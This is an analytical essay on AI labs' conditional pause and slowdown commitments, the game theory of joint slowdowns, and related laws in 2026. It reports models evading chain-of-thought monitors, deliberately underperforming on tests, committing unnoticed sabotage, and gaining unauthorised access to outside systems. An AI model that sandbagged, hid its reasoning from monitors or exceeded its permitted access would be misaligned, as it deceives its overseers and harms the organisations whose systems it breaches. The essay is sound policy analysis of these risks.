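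Other results are worrying because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI reported in its system card that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. OpenAI replied that it had seen these failures mostly when it asked for them, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. On September 9, OpenAI also added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

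Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model with that record should have gone on sale. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard in advance, people could at least have compared the results with it. Instead, OpenAI in effect set the standard at about the same time as it decided that Astra met it.

The July incident makes it even harder to credit the framework for the outcome, because a company whose models have just broken into other organisations' systems has strong reasons to improve its security, whatever it has promised. But the framework probably explains why OpenAI announced a specific risk rating before release, and why it continued to restrict work on a model that had not been involved in the incident. OpenAI accepted a delay of some weeks, which does not show that it would accept a pause of years, as Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have to.

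### What became of the halt clause?

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. The September system card repeated the 2025 definition of the Critical threshold for hacking, and OpenAI was still rating its models as High or Critical in November. The halt clause therefore seems to be unchanged.

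OpenAI's experience looks like the exception in the two-firm example, where the trigger arrives too suddenly for the firm to amend its promise. OpenAI had planned to revise the framework before that could happen, but its tests of Astra raised the possibility of a Critical rating only four weeks after it had rated its best public model as High. Anthropic, by contrast, expected its trigger and had a year to argue about what to do.

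For hacking, the clause may now have little effect. OpenAI has since released two more models with a Critical rating, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It presumably believes that its current safeguards meet a Critical standard and that no halt is required. In September it said that such safeguards must stop malicious users from using the model to attack hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI did not specify what would count as meeting them, so an outsider could not use them to show that a future model had failed.

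The clause could still matter for biological weapons, where OpenAI seems to have learned from the episode or was already better prepared. Astra fell short of the Critical level on all four biological tests that OpenAI now uses for that level, but OpenAI is preparing for a model that reaches it. It has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and is drawing up four detailed scenarios and a list of possible safeguards. If OpenAI turns these into a published standard before it needs one, a halt might be short or unnecessary because the protections would be ready.

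OpenAI could also remove the halt clause fairly easily. It wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. That document defines its top level of hacking risk almost exactly as the Critical threshold is defined, but the attached obligation concerns deployment and includes no explicit duty to halt development. California's 30-day rule on publishing and justifying changes applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes further than the law requires, so it could probably delete the halt clause without having to explain why. The consequence would then mostly be bad publicity.

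### The threshold for AI that improves itself

OpenAI applies the same duty to halt to AI that can take over AI research. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators would show this. The "leading indicator" is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The "lagging indicator" is a jump of one generation, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of this shorter time, and the pace must be sustainable "for several months".

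The main criticism of this threshold is that it would fire too late. Suppose that "several" means six. At five times the 2024 pace, six months would bring 30 months' worth of progress before the lagging indicator was satisfied. The true figure would be higher, because research would not jump to that pace overnight. If it sped up steadily from the 2024 pace to five times that pace over a year, the average would be three times, and the year would bring another 36 months' worth. OpenAI would then have to halt after five and a half years' worth of progress in 18 months. On the same path, a trigger that fired as soon as the pace doubled would do so after three months, with only four and a half months' worth of progress behind it. (Anthropic also uses a doubling, though it measures from a different baseline.)

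The leading indicator could be met sooner, but only once an AI system was already better at research than the best people. By then the system might be doing much of the work on its own successor. OpenAI also named no test for whether a research agent is superhuman and no measure for whether two advances are equivalent. AI companies release models of different sizes at irregular intervals, so people could argue for months about whether a new one counted as a full generation.

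A demanding threshold has some merit, because a single good month might come from a lucky discovery or a large delivery of chips, and a company that halted each time would waste a great deal of effort on false alarms. OpenAI also promised to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. If OpenAI treated self-improvement as it treated hacking, and acted once it could not rule out the Critical level, it would act earlier than the text suggests. But it would give up more than it did with hacking, because a halt would interrupt the research that was putting it ahead of its rivals, just when that research was going fastest.

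OpenAI's models have been moving towards this threshold. In July it rated all the GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement, and in September it did the same for the first Astra. In one test, that model fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. This was below the score that OpenAI uses as a sign of High. A model at that level is meant to be equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Eleven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol was a smaller improvement and stayed below High.

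The new rating required very little of OpenAI. The only specific obligation at the High level of self-improvement is to meet the High security standard, which OpenAI already had to meet because of the model's hacking and biological abilities. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list evaluations for Critical biological and hacking abilities, but for self-improvement they list only High-level evaluations and some "additional informational assessments".

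In the 2025 framework, OpenAI described the High level as an early milestone. It wrote that by the time it reached that level, it would "need to have made significant progress" on the safety research and security that a Critical model would require. Outsiders can now reasonably ask to see that progress, starting with the standard that would end a halt in development.

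## What is a promise to slow down if rivals do the same worth?

The halts that Anthropic and OpenAI promised depended on what their own models could do. In 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies increasingly offered instead to slow down if their rivals did the same. Such a promise does not require a company to do anything until its rivals agree, and early in the year few people expected them to.

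### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two AI companies must each either slow down or race. The table shows one company's payoff, in billions of dollars, for each combination of choices. The payoffs include profits and the company's own losses if something goes badly wrong, and the other company faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 6 | 0 |
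| Company races | 5 in an assurance game, 8 in a prisoner's dilemma | 3 |

If racing alone is worth 5, each company prefers to slow if the other does (6 is more than 5) and to race if the other races (3 is more than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies may still race, but only because neither trusts the other. If racing alone is worth 8, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 3 when both could have had 6.

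In the assurance game, a company that promises to slow if its rival does is honest, because it gains $1 billion by keeping its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping its word would lose it $2 billion, so it will break the promise unless a breach would hurt it even more. But an insincere promise has little expected cost when the rival is unlikely to slow. That cost is at most $20 million if the chance of the rival slowing is 1%, and could reach $1 billion if the chance is 50%. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a company that makes the promise when agreement looks hopeless, and more from one that repeats it once rivals seem ready to accept.

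Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the companies in the prisoner's dilemma. That may be right, but a company that fears a disaster enough could be in the assurance game, since racing alone would be worth less to it than both companies slowing. Outsiders can't tell which game a company is in by watching what it does. In the assurance game, if the company thinks its rival will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 6q and racing is worth 5q + 3(1 − q), so it will slow only if q is above 75%. A sincere company that is 60% confident its rival will slow will therefore race, as an insincere one would.

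If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. A slowdown happens only if both slow down at the same time or one does so first.

Monitoring can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the companies agree to slow down for ten months, the payoffs build up evenly over that time, and a company that catches the other cheating starts racing at once. The cheater earns at a rate of 8 until its rival finds out and 3 afterwards. If the rival takes six months to find out, the cheater ends up with 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, the same as if it had kept the agreement. If the rival finds out sooner, the cheater gets less than 6.

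A company in the prisoner's dilemma may also sincerely want a law that slows everyone. It gets 6 if everyone slows and 3 if everyone races, and a law removes the temptation to race alone. So a company can ask for regulation and refuse to slow down first without contradicting itself, but its voluntary promise to match its rivals still deserves little trust.

### Terms that loosen when rivals are careless

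Some safety frameworks contain the reverse promise, that the company will keep its safeguards unless a rival goes ahead without them. This is a better starting point for the public because the safeguards apply by default, whereas a promise to slow down if rivals do changes nothing until everybody agrees.

The value of such a promise depends on what a developer must do to leave it. METR's suggested wording from 2023 made leaving painful by requiring the developer to admit to the authorities that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is less demanding. OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must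 also remain more protective than the other developer.

If every developer had exactly this clause, none could be the first to use it. But one careless company without the clause could give the others grounds to use theirs. If OpenAI's protections rated 80 out of 100 and a rival released an equally dangerous model with protections rated 20, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 21. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and the more dangerous the rival's model is, the easier it is to argue that another such model adds little risk. Anthropic's old escape clause had the same weakness after 2024.

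In 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI published frameworks that differ in what each company promises to stop and how much that promise depends on rivals.

| Framework | Does the company promise to stop? | Does the promise depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Not firmly; it releases a model that has reached a threshold only after an internal body accepts the argument that it is safe | Yes; the company warned that its own use of the protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
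| Meta | Yes; it stops developing a model if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Indirectly, because the model must "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | Not for training; it may temporarily shut down a running system that makes a catastrophe much more likely | Apparently not, though it may release a risky model if it expects the benefits to be greater |

Meta made the clearest promise to stop, although the word "uniquely" weakens it as rivals catch up. Google DeepMind was the most open about its dependence on others. Outsiders who read its warning would know not to count on the company to act alone, which makes the warning more useful than an unconditional promise that the company would later withdraw.

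### From January to the June post

An agreement to slow down looked unlikely at the start of 2026. In his January essay, Amodei argued that if one company declined to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast. That month at Davos, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. There was almost no chance of that, so his offer committed him to very little, whether or not he meant it. In February, Anthropic gave the poor prospects for a joint pause as a main reason for dropping its own promise to pause.

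The companies' work then made the question more pressing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June, described progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic did not consider full self-improvement inevitable, but thought it could arrive before most institutions were ready.

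Anthropic said it would slow or temporarily pause AI development if other leading developers verifiably agreed to do the same, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude is now helping build the next Claude*. It wrote that a global ability to slow or pause development would "likely be a good thing" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Urges Global Pause in AI Development, Flags 'Self-Improvement' Risk*, 2026), but it did not offer to go first. It argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) but would not start the wider deliberation that was missing.

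According to an analysis from Fudan University, the trigger required well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, under the same conditions, with effective verification. Each requirement is reasonable, but together they make the trigger much less likely. If there were a 50% chance that the American companies would agree, a 20% chance that the Chinese ones would then join them, and a 50% chance that anyone could verify the result, the chance of all three would be 5%.

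Anthropic also planned to work on the verification systems such an agreement would need, according to Tokenfeed. This is better evidence of sincerity than the promise, because a company that meant to keep racing while its rivals slowed down would have a reason to leave verification unsolved. But a company in the prisoner's dilemma might also do this work, since it would like an agreement that binds everyone.

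### What four companies endorsed in September

The idea of a joint slowdown spread quickly after two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems in July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if needed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

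Within nine hours on September 12, leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace. Their statements, recorded by Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, differ a good deal in what they committed anyone to do.

| Company | Statement | What the company undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An essay by Amodei calling for slower progress | To give outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did |
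| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" (Musk) | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Altman) | Nothing specific about pace; Altman also said it would not go public in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | The direction is right, but the details "need working through" (Hassabis) | Nothing specific |

None of the four statements said how much a company would slow down, when it would start or what condition an outsider could check, so Berkowitz put it too strongly in writing that the industry's moguls had "vowed to limit themselves". The statements still had some value, because they made agreement look possible among rivals who had rarely agreed on anything. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. After the four statements, each company had more reason to think that somebody might hold it to its word.

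Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more precise about who had to do what. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was already accelerating AI development, and because the July break-ins had convinced him that a more capable group of similarly misaligned models could do catastrophic damage. He thought within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

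He proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them to check their safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. He thought that some kinds of coordination in the second step would raise legal problems and need government support.

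The first step, embedding evaluators, doesn't slow development, but it could make a later agreement enforceable. Amodei called it the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. In the ten-month example above, an evaluator who notices cheating within weeks removes most of the gain from it. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn, so it kept the only promise in the essay that didn't depend on anyone else.

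Amodei also wrote that if the democracies slowed down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He later put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, yet in September he hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" for work on safety. American companies could not gain two years without falling behind unless their lead grew or China slowed as well. He wanted tight controls on exports to China to widen the lead and diplomacy to get China to slow, so gaining two years depends on governments.

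### The second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

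This is very close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that the law would bind its rivals too. A company in a prisoner's dilemma should want that, and it fits Anthropic's stated objection to pausing alone, though critics might call the change convenient.

Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believed AI could be built safely. He added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is another conditional commitment, but it doesn't depend on rivals. It depends on a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody outside the company can observe. They would also have to reach that conclusion when it would be most damaging to them. A reader can take the commitment as a sincere statement of intent but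 could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

OpenAI published its own call for shared standards and limits on superintelligence, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, on the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). By the end of November, the two companies were asking for broadly compatible things. This brought the condition in Anthropic's June promise closer to being met, but it remained unmet because the companies had announced no agreement to slow down together.

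### What Anthropic gave up without an agreement

Anthropic slowed some of its work twice in the second half of 2026. The first slowdown followed several incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet through a badly configured test environment run by another organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported another case from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

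Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, as well as the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. The company had earlier argued that it would have no immediate need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

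This pause resembled OpenAI's two-week pause in the same period, in that both companies were reacting to their own models' misconduct and had good selfish reasons to fix it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon asked whether the pauses were a success for the July letter, but hoped that next time companies would act before "any absurd loss of control events".

The delay that Amodei announced in November comes closer to that. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In a paragraph quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because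 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. But it is much shorter than the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

Anthropic also accepted some lesser burdens. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. And after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.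 Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait was roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one proposed for everyone.

Anthropic delayed more training in the nine months after it dropped its promise to pause than it is known to have delayed in the 29 months when the promise was in force. This counts against the idea that only a binding promise could make the company slow down. It doesn't show that the promise was useless, because the models of 2026 were far more dangerous and the public far more alarmed. Nor does it show that Anthropic would have accepted the long pause that the old policy might have required, since the company chose the length of this delay and can end it at any time.

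### Is the slowdown sincere?

Much of the doubt concerns money. Anthropic published its June post while it was preparing to go public. In September, Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, pointed out that Amodei was worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Altman did postpone OpenAI's offering, citing safety work, though the company may have had other reasons too. Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion, and its shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later it announced the training delay, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

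That rise matters for anyone who treats the delay as a costly signal. On a company worth about $1 trillion, 7% is $70 billion. If investors reward a company for delaying, a careless company could gain by delaying too, and outsiders couldn't use a delay to tell careful companies from careless ones. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have concluded that Anthropic was far enough ahead to spare the time. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of slowing down had worried some companies that build on these models.

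Other critics think the companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their talk of slowing down was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

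The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown suits whoever is in front, and Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning. But a unilateral delay lets rivals catch up, so Anthropic's delay in November is some evidence against the suspicion and partly answers Sacks. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had slowed down entirely alone. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after another security failure, so Anthropic gave up less ground than a six-week delay would suggest.

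A slowdown is also hard to verify. Archimedes, a commenter on the LessWrong post, asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Others replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for very little gain. These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic lied outright, especially since more than 100 people were changing jobs. They are less effective against the possibility Archimedes described, in which every public statement is true but the original schedule had plenty of slack. Only people who have seen that schedule can tell how much time Anthropic lost.

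The embedded evaluators could in principle find out whether Anthropic is really slowing down, but Karpf doubts that they have enough power. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and Karpf objected that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without such penalties can still tell rivals whether the slowdown is real, which is the information rivals need in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information is not enough if the rivals have no way to respond.

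RogerDearnaley, another commenter, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe. If a joint slowdown raised the chance to 90%, Anthropic would rather join one than lead the race. On those figures, it is in an assurance game and its promise is honest.

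But the conclusion depends on how much the company trusts itself. A third commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe at under 1% if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first under his leadership. Someone who believed that would prefer racing alone (99%) to a joint slowdown (90%), and would face a prisoner's dilemma even with unselfish motives. So a company that is very confident it will be careful may be less likely to honour a promise to slow down with others.

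Amodei defends Anthropic's position at the front by arguing that good practices there spread to rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He thought that Anthropic sometimes did the right thing when it hurt the company in the near term and sometimes didn't, which is hard to dispute given its record in 2026.

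Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of one-off decisions. The November delay was still a one-off decision. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Whenever it restarts, it could publish the standard it set for itself and the evidence that it met it, so that rivals would know what they were being asked to match.

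## How have governments' conditional promises fared?

By late 2026, Amodei and Altman were both asking for limits that only governments could impose on every company at once. Governments had already accepted conditional promises from AI companies and made others themselves, but most of these lapsed or changed before anyone had to make a large sacrifice. Outside AI, several governments and institutions have made promises whose conditions were met, and these give a better idea of what happens when a promise takes effect.

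### What companies and ministers promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary promises to the British and South Korean governments, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the large American developers alongside companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

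Few pause commitments are worded more strongly than the strongest Seoul promise. But each company set its own thresholds, and no outsider had the power to decide that a model had crossed one. The companies could also let their approaches "evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and published its reasons. This followed the Seoul procedure for changes, even though it withdrew much of what the strongest Seoul promise required.

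Ten months after the deadline, only twelve of the eventual twenty signatories had published frameworks, even though publication is the easiest part of the promise to check.

The governments did worse than the companies. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement the day after the companies made their promises. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could evade human oversight or help terrorists acquire biological weapons. They aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the French summit. China took part in the talks but did not sign the statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments.

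The February 2025 Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Its final declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes international meetings as having turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

A company could write its framework alone, and anyone could list the companies that had not. Shared thresholds required 28 parties to agree, so no single government was clearly to blame when none were set. The ministers had also promised only an "ambition", so breaking the promise had almost no consequences for them.

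### Thresholds set above existing models

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report to the US government on any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (such as additions and multiplications). They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, then the leading model, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

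The rule therefore seemed to require almost nothing of anyone, but the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- or fivefold each year, and the threshold was only about one year's growth above GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which outside estimates suggest was the first model past the threshold of 10^26 operations.

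The timing looks suspicious, but Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so the approach of the threshold probably had little to do with it. A change of government can end a promise whatever has happened to the trigger. Other rules used the same number or one close to it:

| Rule | Threshold (training operations) | What crossing it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
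| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Assessing and reducing the gravest risks | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | A safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and no release if the risk was unreasonable | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US "AI Diffusion" export rule, January 2025 | 10^26, for models with unpublished weights | A licence for many exports of the weights | The Commerce Department announced its repeal in May 2025 |
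| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, with more duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publishing a safety framework and following it | In force since January 2026 |

A computing threshold is easier to check than a capability threshold, because a company knows how many chips it ran and for how long. But computing is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and a model with that ability would fall well below a 10^26 threshold.

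Legislators have mostly worried about the opposite mistake of burdening small companies as computing gets cheaper. The July 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act again set the threshold at 10^26 and would have let officials raise it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no power to lower it.

### When a published promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, which makes it riskier to secretly ignore a promise.

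Under SB 53, the company still decides what to promise. If its framework forbids releasing a certain model, it can change the framework first, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. The fine is also small. In the example of two firms considering a pause, even the careful firm would lose $2 billion by pausing, 2,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation. SB 53 mainly makes breaches easier to establish and puts changes on the public record, so most of its effect depends on how much companies fear the publicity.

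In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter rule, a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. When it takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. However, developers will still be able to rewrite their frameworks.

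The EU's rules leave companies less freedom. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. They choose the criteria for acceptable risk, but have to set them in advance, justify them, and send their frameworks and any later changes to a regulator, the AI Office. They can rewrite a promise, but the AI Office can find that the new version falls short of the law.

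Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is close to the careful firm's cost of pausing but far below the careless firm's $10 billion. A company that left the Code would still be bound by the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code and still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

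State laws also depend on Congress not overriding them. In June 2026, legislators circulated a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have blocked, for three years, state laws specifically about developing AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the provision blocking state laws. Congress could therefore release a company from California's requirement that it follow its own framework.

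### Bills that would let the government say no

By December 2026 the political mood had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal bills, none of which had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approves it, which would avoid much of the argument over whether a trigger has occurred. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

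The SAFE AI Act is the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into development. Hashim and colleagues pointed out that CAISI could use this power to in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company could not escape such a limit by editing its own policy, as Anthropic did when it redefined its threshold for AI research. But CAISI would need to measure how fast capabilities were growing, and OpenAI's definition of a "generation" of progress shows how hard that is to specify.

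One of the bill's three sponsors, Sara Jacobs, said in a press release that it would ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their safety would depend on officials instead, and most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, limits on growth could begin in July 2028, well after the date by which Amodei feared that misaligned AI might be able to take over the internet. However, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

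The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that a model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by evading its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with fresh findings. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court.

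A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, or up to $900 million per violation over 90 days. Some companies might accept the fines to keep a valuable model running, but wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives are unlikely to accept being prosecuted for the same reason.

These terms allow the Secretary to act but don't require it. The step closest to automatic comes earlier, when an independent verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A Secretary who feared that a suspension would help China could still do nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security and require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan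 AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

### Blocking a model without an announced trigger

The US government had already blocked a model without any of these bills. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. The review could last up to 30 days and would focus on hacking and other national security concerns. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing.

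Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

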